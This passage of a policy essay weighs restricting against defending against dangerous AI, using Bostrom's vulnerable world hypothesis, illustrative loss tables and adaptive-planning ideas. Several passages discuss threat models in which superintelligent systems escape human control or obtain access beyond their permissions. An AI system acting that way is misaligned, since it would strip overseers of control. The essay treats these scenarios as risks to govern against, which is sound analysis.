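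Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

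In the default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from secretly preparing an attack, no institution reliably solves the gravest problems between states, and people's motives vary widely. A few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this and that no threat of punishment would deter them. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, and if each could destroy a city, civilization would not survive.

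He finds several milder responses insufficient. Ending all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones helps, but it only delays the danger if attack keeps its advantage over defense indefinitely. Persuading half of the potential attackers to give up might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a new weapon would require. The possibilities range over several factors of ten, so halving the number of attackers would change the outcome in few of them.

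That leaves extremely effective policing and strong global governance. Bostrom's example of such policing is a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI reviews the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would also be necessary, because a pandemic that killed billions could start in a single state that refused to monitor its people. Bostrom adds that such a system would take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. Governments might therefore have to build it in advance and keep it mostly unused.

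Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as a reason for more surveillance and global governance, and he thinks this reason is stronger the more probable the hypothesis is, roughly in proportion. People often read this as a recommendation of mass surveillance, but he calls the truth of the hypothesis an open question and declines to judge whether the reason outweighs the dangers, which include despotism and a world government that nobody could replace.

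In *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That scarcity matters for weapons that require many attackers, but much less for a pathogen that one person could release.

In *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, Tabarrok argues that a panopticon is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent catastrophe. Good vaccines or protective equipment could also stop an engineered pandemic if they were cheap enough compared with the virus, and a state that watched everyone might have little interest in preventing one. Commenters replied that a black ball is by definition a technology that such defenses fail to stop, and that an antidote, once discovered, must still be delivered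 everywhere in time.

The reply about definitions is correct, but it helps Bostrom less than it seems to. If a black ball is whatever defeats ordinary defenses, then anyone who proposes a panopticon has to show that a real technology is a black ball, and Tabarrok's vaccine example is relevant to that. The point about delivery is stronger, and the Firefox attacks described earlier are a small example of it.

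In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that researchers can avoid what Bostrom calls black balls, technologies that by default destroy the civilization that invents them. He also warns that surveillance could drift into totalitarianism and radicalize people, which would create more attackers. Bostrom's reasoning weakens the point about radicalization, because if halving the number of attackers reduces the risk only slightly, doubling it should increase the risk only slightly. The damage to freedom is a better reason to resist surveillance than the risk of creating more attackers.

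Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the hypothesis seriously but suspects there are other solutions. He asks whether people could design surveillance that detects catastrophic plots and still leaves everyone at least as free as today. He thinks there is room for improvement because most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight. Barnett and Scher suggest using AI systems as monitors and then wiping their memories, which could be one component of such a system. Neither proposal is a worked-out design, and whoever controls the monitors could still misuse them.

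### Different answers to the three governability questions

Toner answers the questions about spread, the frontier and control of AI systems separately, and her case against long-term nonproliferation covers only spread. She is pessimistic about using firmware in chips to stop terrorists, but thinks the same technology might help verify an agreement between the United States and China. She excludes loss of control from that case because people have long adapted to criminals' use of tools but have no experience of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

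The strategies people recommend reflect all three answers:

| | Limiting spread | Limiting the frontier | Controlling the systems | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not feasible | No need for drastic measures | Feasible | Resilience |
| Toner | Feasible for a while | More realistic | Adaptation may not be enough | Delay, then resilience |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Feasible against terrorists | Only through the threat of sabotage | Probably lost if AI research is fully automated at top speed | Nonproliferation and deterrence |
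| Scher and colleagues | Not feasible for existing models | Feasible by treaty | Nobody yet knows how | A ban on superintelligence |

Scher and colleagues' row contains two pessimistic answers and ends in the strictest form of restriction. Many campaigners reason the same way. Andrea Miotti urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026). In August, he and Tolga Bilge had written about the reported closure of the OpenAI team that judged whether the company's models were too dangerous. That post, *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (2026), appeared on the blog of the campaign group ControlAI. The group's website, *Superintelligent AI*, presents prohibition as a way to prevent human extinction. Perrigo links bills in the United States and Britain to fears that powerful systems will escape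 human control in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

The argument has three steps: if companies build superintelligence, nobody will be able to control it; the harm will then be too great to repair; and governments can still stop companies from building it, so they should. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) illustrates the fear behind the first two steps, predicting an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. Aguirre (2025) supports the last step in Chapter 8 of his book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, where he argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most mental work) is not inevitable and proposes ways to prevent it.

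Calling AI "ungovernable" can support opposite policies, depending on what the word means. If nobody can stop people from building a system, prohibition is pointless. If nobody could control the finished system, prohibition becomes more attractive, provided governments can still enforce it. This argument for prohibition depends on that optimistic assumption as much as the argument for resilience depends on effective defenses, and it weakens every year as training costs fall.

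*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from a similar fear but considers what happens if development continues. It expects society to end up in a lasting "state of vulnerability", in which a capable system has, or could get, enough access and resources to cause a loss of control as soon as it malfunctions or turns out to have harmful goals. Few of the paths it maps stay safe for as long as the system is in use. Companies could lower the risk by giving systems fewer permissions, but this would stop helping once a system could obtain access for itself.

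### People who combine restriction and defense

Buterin distrusts central power and is best known for promoting defense, but he also describes a way to pause AI worldwide, which he would support if convinced that legal liability was too weak. In *d/acc*, he suggests fitting industrial AI chips, though not consumer devices, with a component that needs new signatures every week from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. In an emergency, withholding signatures could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years.

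The same signatures would work for every chip, so no government could keep its own military's chips running while everyone else's stopped. The plan is therefore fairly consistent with Buterin's distrust of central power. But any one of the three bodies could halt industrial AI everywhere by refusing to sign, and somebody would have to decide what counts as an emergency. Chips sold before the scheme began would lack the component, so governments would have to adopt the scheme well before they needed it.

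A rough calculation supports the length of the pause Buterin proposes. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, developers left with a tenth of their computing power would make up the difference in about 1.3 years, and developers left with a hundredth in about 2.6. They might take longer, since research needs computing power too. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects that within about five years a laptop will do what requires a supercomputer today. He wants to use the time to build defenses.

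Some people who reject Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI still accept their policies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes almost every step of their argument, yet concedes that their conclusions may be correct, for nearly the opposite reason. If AI is exceptional, it is especially important not to slow down defenders while adversaries improve their attacks. This argument shows that defense is urgent, but it does not show that defense will be enough. The essay names engineered pathogens as the most concrete catastrophic risk, and biology is where defenders have the most trouble keeping up.

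In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for a RAND project, Mazarr's doubts about enforcement lead him to favor resilience. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Mazarr finds that threat not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and neither would know when to strike. He recommends that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programs, cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists' use of AI for biological weapons, and make their societies harder to damage.

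Mazarr's "mutual restraint" mostly means refraining from attacks. He wants the United States to keep investing in AI so that it doesn't fall far behind. His plan also depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give societies time to adapt. Someone who shared his doubts about sabotage but expected superintelligence to arrive suddenly would have much less reason to rely on resilience.

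### Whether preference drives the verdict

The conclusion that nobody can govern AI would be convenient for someone who dislikes central power, just as the opposite conclusion would be for someone who wants stronger institutions. Nielsen believes motivated reasoning is common on all sides of the debate about extinction risk from superintelligence. *AI is Not Normal Technology* attributes the popularity of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly to people wanting it to be true, and its own author admits to the same wish. Toner suspects that some advocates of nonproliferation talk about terrorists because their real worry, an AI takeover, sounds less respectable.

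These are the impressions of participants in the debate, and none of the three cites a study measuring the effect. Toner's suspicion also concerns the reasons people give in public, which may differ from the reasons they believe. Commercial interests provide some circumstantial evidence, since Nvidia campaigned against restricting open models and sells chips to the people who run them. But a view that benefits a company financially can still be correct.

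Dislike of central power and a pessimistic verdict on AI's governability could also go together without bias. A control that has to reach millions of people is both harder to enforce and more oppressive than one that covers a few data centers. As dangerous models get cheaper, controls therefore become less feasible and less acceptable, and an unbiased observer might lose confidence in both at once. Professional background may matter too. Nielsen thinks economists, physicists and security experts have different intuitions about which dangers and defenses are possible, whatever their politics.

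An experiment could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give everyone the same facts about how AI spreads, but tell some people that the proposed remedy is a powerful new agency and others that it is a modest change in liability law. They could then ask everyone how fast they expect dangerous models to spread. A remedy that nobody has adopted yet has no bearing on the answer, so a difference between the groups would suggest that people's dislike of a remedy was affecting their view of the facts.

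Buterin is a counterexample to the simplest version of the suspicion, because he dislikes central control but still thinks a worldwide pause could work for a year or two. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to classify, because they would oppose nonproliferation even if it worked. Proof that governments could enforce it would remove one of their objections but probably wouldn't change their strategy.

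## Choosing when governability is uncertain

A government has to choose a policy based on a verdict about governability that might be wrong. It can't wait for the argument to end, because capable models keep spreading and some controls that are possible now may not be later.

Suppose a dangerous capability is about to appear. Controls on it will either hold, keeping it from most attackers for as long as that is useful, or fail. The government can put all its effort into restriction, all of it into defense, or combine the two. The figures in the table are invented. Each gives the total loss from attacks and from the policy itself, including lost freedom.

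| | If restriction would hold | If restriction would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict | 10 | 90 |
| Defend | 40 | 50 |
| Combine | 20 | 60 |

Restriction alone works very well if it holds, but if it fails the result is disastrous because nobody has prepared. Defense alone leads to similar losses whether or not restriction would have held. Those losses are slightly lower in the first column because a capability that controls could contain probably spreads more slowly even without them. Combining the two does somewhat worse than the better single strategy in each column because part of the effort turns out to be unnecessary or useless.

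### Expected loss, regret and the value of finding out

Let p be the chance that restriction would hold. The expected loss of a policy is the average of its two losses, weighted by how likely each is:

- Restrict: 90 − 80p
- Defend: 50 − 10p
- Combine: 60 − 40p

Combining restriction and defense has the lowest expected loss when p is between 1/3 and 3/4. Defense alone is better below that range, and restriction alone is better above it. Two officials who put p at 0.4 and 0.7 disagree about whether restriction will probably hold, but both should choose the combination.

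A government can also compare policies without using p by looking at regret, the difference between a policy's loss and the loss of the best policy in the same circumstances. The best policy is to restrict if restriction would hold (a loss of 10) and to defend if it would fail (a loss of 50). Restricting brings a regret of 40 if restriction fails, defending brings a regret of 30 if restriction would have held, and combining the two brings a regret of 10 in either case.

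In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, Tokson (2024) recommends maximin, a more cautious rule under which policymakers choose the policy with the best worst case. He uses it to argue for regulating AI early. But with these losses maximin selects defense, whose worst loss is 50, over combining (60) and restriction (90). Maximin supports regulation only if regulation would prevent the worst case, and here the worst case is that regulation fails. The rule also doesn't depend on how likely the worst case is, so it would still select defense at p = 0.99, when the expected loss is about 40 for defense and 11 for restriction.

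Learning whether AI is governable before choosing would reduce a government's expected loss. At p = 0.5, the expected losses are 50 for restricting, 45 for defending and 40 for combining. If the government learned the answer first, it would restrict half the time, at a loss of 10, and defend half the time, at a loss of 50. Its expected loss would be 30, which is 10 less than for combining. The reduction is the same at every p between 1/3 and 3/4, because the loss from combining is always 10 more than the loss from the choice the government would make if it knew the answer. At p = 0.1 the reduction is only 3, since the government would probably defend anyway.

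This supports the recommendation in Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay that governments make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. They point out that researchers know remarkably little about how attackers use AI, partly because incident databases rely on news reports. They also want officials to consider how any AI policy would affect the evidence available. For example, open-weight models make outside research easier, while hosted models make it easier to monitor users.

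### When combining makes things worse

The case for combining the two strategies depends on the losses of 20 and 60, which are based on the assumption that the strategies help each other, or at least that each keeps most of its value alongside the other. Defenses can help, for example, by already being in place when a control fails.

Suppose instead that combining only averages the losses of the two strategies, as it might if the government spent half its budget on each and got half the result. The losses would then be 25 and 70. Combining would never have a lower expected loss than both other policies, because an average can't be lower than both numbers it averages. At p = 4/7, all three policies have an expected loss of about 44. Combining would still have the smallest maximum regret, at 20. A government that trusts its estimate of p would have no reason to combine, but one that mainly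 wants to avoid a large mistake would.

Restriction and defense can also interfere with each other. If the losses from combining them were 35 and 85, combining them would never have the lowest expected loss, and it would have the highest for any p between 1/6 and 7/8. Its maximum regret would be 35, compared with 30 for defense alone.

Publishing model weights is the clearest example of how restriction and defense can interfere with each other. Suppose a government limits who can train or use models with advanced hacking skills, but also encourages developers to publish equally capable models so that every hospital and school can defend itself. Attackers can use the published models too, so if the controls would otherwise have worked, the government loses much of their benefit. If the controls would have failed anyway, they have still made it harder for defenders to get good models and used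 money that could have gone to repairs.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue for this reason that compromise between the two approaches is unlikely to work. They say nonproliferation might help contain a superintelligence but would worsen the ordinary risks of AI, while open releases would do the reverse. These two policies do conflict, but the objection doesn't apply to measures such as transparency, which they say needs no compromise because it helps in any case. It also doesn't apply to resilience measures such as hospital generators, which don't weaken chip controls. Only one of their four groups of resilience measures includes any that conflict with nonproliferation.

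Even open releases interfere less with restriction if a government separates the two by time or by subject. Developers could publish a model once attackers can already download an equivalent, or publish models that write software well but know little virology. *Converging Risks* (2026), a report by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends a similar division, in which governments would delay or restrict broad access to capabilities that favor attackers while strengthening the use of AI for defense. The Future of Life Institute funded the report, but Toner, who is more skeptical of restriction, proposes something close to it.

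A simple test for any proposed combination is how it does at p = 4/7, where restriction and defense are equally good. A combination with a loss of 20 when restriction holds passes if its loss when restriction fails is below about 77, which leaves a fair amount of room for error in the original estimate of 60.

### Whether anyone can name the odds

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can supply the numbers for such a calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from records of past ones, and a poker player can work out the odds from the rules. An AI catastrophe has no comparable record and no precise model, so forecasters can offer only personal judgments. Narayanan and Kapoor also see no reliable way to measure the benefits that people miss when a policy restricts AI, or to quantify the harm when a state breaches the principle that it should not limit freedom on the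 basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group concerned about AI put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 0.25 and a group of skeptics put it at 0.001, a 250-fold difference. There is little reason to expect much better agreement on whether restriction would hold.

Lohn thinks part of the trouble is that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. In his example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence in favor of rolling a star, which he calls the belief, is 1/6 because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6 because only two sides are definitely blank. A reasonable guess at the probability is 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen. The gap between belief and plausibility measures your ignorance, which the 1/3 alone doesn't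 show.

The same method can show whether ignorance matters for a decision. Suppose the evidence that restriction would hold has a weight of 0.4, the evidence that it would fail has a weight of 0.3, and the remaining 0.3 is ignorance. Belief is then 0.4 and plausibility is 0.7. Combining restriction and defense is the best policy in the original table anywhere between those values, so the government can act without resolving its ignorance. With weights like those of the die, the range would be 0.17 to 0.67, which includes values at which defense alone is better, so more evidence could change the decision. Lohn warns that belief and plausibility do not always work as limits on probability, particularly when experts contradict one another.

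*Dark Speculation* (2025) raises a more basic problem: nobody can list all the harms that frontier AI might cause, let alone assign them probabilities. The table of losses has only two columns and omits, for instance, the possibility that restriction holds and the government then uses the controls against its critics. Omitting a possibility like that could mislead a government more than a poor estimate of p.

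Tokson replies that governments have long regulated risks they could not measure precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He also thinks forecasters have a better basis for their estimates than Narayanan and Kapoor claim. They can break the risk of extinction into components, such as whether anyone builds AI more capable than people and whether it pursues harmful goals, look for precedents for each, and multiply the estimates. This makes the reasoning easier to check, but the errors multiply too. If the estimates for three components are each off by a factor of 3, the result could be off by a factor of 27. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* argues more modestly that stated probabilities let others see when forecasters change their minds and who has been accurate.

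A government that refuses to state a probability still acts as if it had one. For anyone who accepts the losses in the original table, choosing defense alone over combining implies a p below 1/3, and choosing restriction alone implies a p above 3/4. The first threshold is useful to know because someone might be sure that restriction is a poor bet and still hesitate to say that its chance of success is less than one in three.

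Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that they don't accept the losses either, and that some restrictions are illegitimate whatever the odds. That position is coherent, but it is an objection of principle that would stand even if restriction were certain to work, so it isn't evidence that restriction would fail.

Their own alternative is robustness, which means preferring policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. None of the three policies in the table fully meets this standard, because each does worse than another in at least one column. Policymakers would therefore have to decide how much regret they can tolerate. If the limit is 10, only combining stays within it.

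### Robust decision making and adaptive plans

Researchers at RAND have spent decades developing methods for making decisions without agreed probabilities. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the best known, robust decision making, as aiming for better decisions instead of better predictions. Analysts use a computer model to simulate each policy in many possible futures, then look for the conditions in which it does badly.

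In *Tough enough?*, Mogensen and Thorstad (2020) describe an early application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-saving technology and a combination of both. They modeled many different energy users and set a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, such as the effect of energy prices on growth. A search program picked 1,611 combinations of values to represent the full range. Robalino and Lempert then narrowed the uncertain quantities to the five that mattered most and measured each policy's regret in every scenario.

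The combined policy did not always beat the tax alone. It could do so if energy users had varied preferences and the new technology either got cheaper as more people used it or its users learned something that helped it spread. Finally, analysts search the full range for counterexamples and revise the policies if they find any. A study of AI could work the same way, varying how fast training costs fall, how quickly open-weight models catch up and how many machines receive security fixes.

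Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that the method tacitly relies on probabilities. A related rule, which Starr proposed in 1966, favors the policy that is best for the largest share of possible probabilities. In the original table, defense is best for 33 percent of the values of p, combining for 42 percent and restriction for 25 percent, so Starr's rule favors combining. But measuring shares treats every value of p as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that p is 0.5. Someone who refuses to name a probability would have trouble justifying that one. Mogensen and Thorstad consider the reply that the range describes a state of ignorance and does not contain one correct value. They think the worry is harder to answer when analysts count futures, since exactly one future will happen.

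They also note that the method is too new to have a track record on decisions whose results take decades to appear. It is still useful for finding out when a plan would fail, which doesn't require counting futures.

In adaptive planning, planners also choose signposts to watch and set trigger points at which they will switch to a prepared alternative. *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics* uses the example of the Thames Estuary 2100 Project, which has to plan further ahead than climate models can reliably predict local conditions. Planners in that position might raise the river walls now, reserve land for a new barrier, and build it only after the sea has risen by a set amount.

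Climate researchers have models to run these methods on. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) used several models of the climate and economy without assigning a probability to each, and found that allowing for the uncertainty favors faster emissions cuts. Work on AI is far behind and consists mostly of argument and institutional design. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for generating tens of thousands of scenarios to test AI policies, but its author knows of nobody who is doing so.

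*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) offers the most developed design. AI companies' safety policies already contain triggers, such as a capability test that requires stronger safeguards before release. Mengesha objects that each company's triggers are internal and mostly concern prevention, so in a crisis the people in charge would not know what anyone else planned to do. He proposes a public registry of planned responses. An independent panel would write scenarios, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had committed. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans.

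Uncertainty can make cooperation collapse, as Mengesha shows with an experiment on climate change. Participants could avoid a disaster by contributing enough money together, but they contributed too little when they didn't know where the danger point was. If governments are similarly unsure when AI becomes too dangerous, each may expect the others not to cooperate. Plans filed in the registry could reduce that doubt. Mengesha thinks worldwide coordination is unrealistic for now and expects coordination to start within single countries or between close allies. He has not tested the registry, and he concedes that organizations might file plans they can't or won't carry out.

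RAND researchers have also argued for resilience as a hedge. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) considers four possible futures in which AI brings large benefits but the costs of accidents and misuse range from small to overwhelming. Jackson argues that a country that gets advanced AI second could overtake the leader if it handles those costs slightly better. In his illustration, the second country's costs are 5 percent lower.

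How long the second country takes to catch up depends heavily on the size of the leader's costs. Suppose the leader has a two-year head start and both countries get the same yearly benefits. If the leader's costs equal 90 percent of its benefits, the second country catches up about six years after the leader started. If they equal 10 percent, it takes more than 360 years. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters most in the worse futures, and this calculation suggests it gives little competitive advantage in the better ones. His futures also differ in how much harm AI does, not in whether restriction would hold, so they support spending on resilience against severe harm but don't show that resilience is better than restriction.

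### Steps that nobody can undo

The calculations so far assume that a government chooses only once. In practice it can often change its policy as it learns more, but only if its first choice leaves the alternatives open.

Suppose p is 0.5, losses build up evenly over time, and everyone finds out halfway through whether restriction would hold. A government that began with defense, without publishing any weights, could then switch to restriction if that would work, which would cut its expected loss from 45 to 37.5. If it defended by publishing the dangerous model's weights, it could not switch, because nobody can recall them, and its expected loss would stay at 45. A government that began by combining restriction and defense would have the lowest expected loss, 35.

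A government that began with restriction alone would have an expected loss of 40, but only if it could switch to defense immediately. It can't train engineers, replace old control systems or build vaccine factories in a day, so its expected loss would be closer to the 50 it would face if it never switched. This is a reason to start building defenses early even if restriction seems likely to hold.

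Restriction can also be hard to undo, because governments may not give back powers they took in an emergency. The US government eventually gave up its controls on encryption, but the surveillance powers it gained after the invention of dynamite lasted. Suppose a control that holds has some chance of outliving the danger, which would add 60 to the total loss. At p = 0.5, combining restriction with defense would be worse than defense alone if that chance were above one in six.

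Publishing a model's weights is harder to reverse than passing a surveillance law, because a legislature can repeal the law, however unlikely that seems, but no authority can delete every copy of the weights. However, published weights matter less as newer models overtake them, while a powerful agency may grow. Legislators can also reduce the danger of a surveillance law in advance by making it expire unless they renew it, limiting what the agency may do with the information it collects, and giving someone outside the agency the power to inspect it.

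Waiting can be irreversible too, because some of Barnett's points of no return could pass if nobody acts. For example, chips that leave the factory without location checks may stay in use for years. A government that postpones every restriction until it is sure may therefore end up choosing defense by default.

### An order of action

These considerations suggest starting with measures that are useful whether or not restriction would hold, such as faster delivery of security fixes, reporting of AI incidents, independent tests of new models and backup power for hospitals. Mazarr and Agachi (2025) compare six possible strategies in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* and finish with several steps that they consider worthwhile under any of them. Such measures still compete for money, so officials should start with those that prevent the most harm per dollar.

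Steps that keep restriction possible but commit a government to very little, such as a register of large chip clusters, also belong at the start. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States avoid disaster on the way to highly capable AI, whatever course it takes, and keep as many long-term options open as possible. They do not propose to restrict the pace of progress, so a supporter of their strategy could accept the register and still oppose using it to enforce a pause.

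Reversible restrictions come next. A developer can limit a new model to vetted defenders for several months, and a government can require a license that expires after a year. The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that a government can switch off a hosted model and allow it back within weeks. If such a restriction proves useless, society loses some months of benefits but keeps its other options, and if it works, the government can renew it. Either way, officials learn something about whether controls hold.

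In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) applies similar reasoning to governments' own use of AI. Under his framework, which nobody has tested, agencies would classify each use partly by whether they could reverse a mistake, and would tighten controls automatically when warning signs appear.

Steps that nobody can undo should come last. These include publishing the weights of a model with a new and dangerous capability, and creating surveillance powers that would be very hard to remove. A government should take such a step only if the benefit of acting now exceeds the value of what it could learn by waiting. At p = 0.2, for example, defense alone has the lowest expected loss, and knowing the truth would be worth 6. Suppose open release would improve defense by 3. Waiting is better if a few months of testing would settle whether restriction holds, but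 release is better if testing could provide only a quarter of the full value, or 1.5.

This order would not satisfy someone who thinks the next generation of models could escape human control. They would see training the model as the greatest irreversible step and a temporary halt as a reversible restriction. This reasoning is sound if the fear is justified and the halt is temporary. MIRI's draft treaty says its prohibition could last for decades, so a government considering it should treat the long-term enforcement powers as an irreversible step, even though it could later lift the halt.

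### Signals for changing course

Planners who can change course need evidence to decide when to do so. Good candidates are how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, how concentrated computing power is and how quickly repairs are made, because each bears directly on whether restriction or defense is working.

| Signal | Recent evidence | Who could measure it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
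| How far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking | Four to seven months in July 2026, and broadly unchanged in December | The UK's AI Security Institute and Epoch AI | Developers train toward public tests, and the best closed models may be unreleased |
| How concentrated the necessary computing power is | A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train | Export-control officials, using a register of large clusters | Smuggled chips, and new methods that need fewer chips |
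| How quickly defenders repair flaws | Maintainers had patched about 12 percent of the flaws Anthropic reported by November 2026 | National cybersecurity agencies and companies that scan the internet for outdated software | Users may not install the patches, and easy repairs can hide serious flaws |

A longer lag and more concentrated computing power are evidence that restriction would hold, so they raise p. Faster repairs leave p unchanged but reduce the losses from defense. Suppose faster repairs lowered those losses from 40 and 50 to 25 and 35, and the losses from combining to 12 and 52. Combining would then be best when p was between 0.57 and 0.95, instead of between 1/3 and 3/4. A government with better defenses would therefore need more confidence in restriction before spending anything on it.

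A single reading should rarely change the policy. Suppose p starts at 0.5, and that a lag of more than six months would appear 80 percent of the time if restriction would hold and 40 percent of the time if it would fail. A long lag raises p to 0.67, which still favors combining in the original table. A short lag lowers it to 0.25, which favors defense. This signal is worth 1, compared with 10 for knowing the truth. A second, independent signal of the same quality would raise the combined value to 2.2, partly because two long lags would raise p to 0.8 and justify restriction alone. But two indexes that use many of the same tests are not independent. A government would learn more by adding a different kind of evidence, such as what criminals are using.

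Officials also have to decide how sensitive the triggers should be. False alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the rules, as Mengesha notes, while missed signals let harm build up unnoticed. One solution is to require more evidence for responses that are harder to reverse. A single worrying test could justify delaying a release by a month, since the developer can easily reverse the delay. A government might require several measurements over a year to agree before it allowed the release of a dangerous model's weights or created a permanent agency.

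The measurements have to be frequent enough to be useful. Xavier suggests reviewing controls every three or six months, but open-weight models trail by about five months in hacking, so attackers could catch up between two six-monthly reviews. Secrecy could cause a worse delay. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* warns that if governments and companies classify important developments for as long as possible, a signpost may not become visible until it is already time to act. FAS wants policymakers to ask of any proposal whether the evidence that could change their minds will arrive before the risks are locked in, and whether they can speed it up. If it won't arrive in time, they have to prepare for several outcomes at once, which costs more.

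An accurate signal can also support the wrong conclusion. The lag of open-weight models reflects the controls in place at the time, companies' secrecy, and their defenses against distillation, so its length alone doesn't prove that chip controls work or that stronger ones would fail. Officials could learn more by recording when each control began and comparing capabilities that face different controls. If the lag grew for hacking but not for general skills after a rule aimed at hacking, that would be much better evidence that the rule worked than growth in both.

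Someone without a stake in the result should do the measuring. Anthropic's own two counts of patched flaws differ almost threefold, so a trigger based on one might have fired when a trigger based on the other would not have. Governments have the same problem, because an agency that runs a control has a reason to report that the control works.

Everyone involved should agree on the triggers before seeing the results, because afterward each side will be tempted to explain away those it dislikes. Mengesha suggests that companies could post bonds that they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own conditions were met. He also points out that existing commitments can adapt in the wrong direction. For example, Anthropic's framework allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor reaches a dangerous capability without them. A government can't easily fine itself for ignoring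 a trigger, but it can write expiry dates into its restrictions, so that each one ends unless officials present current evidence that it still works.
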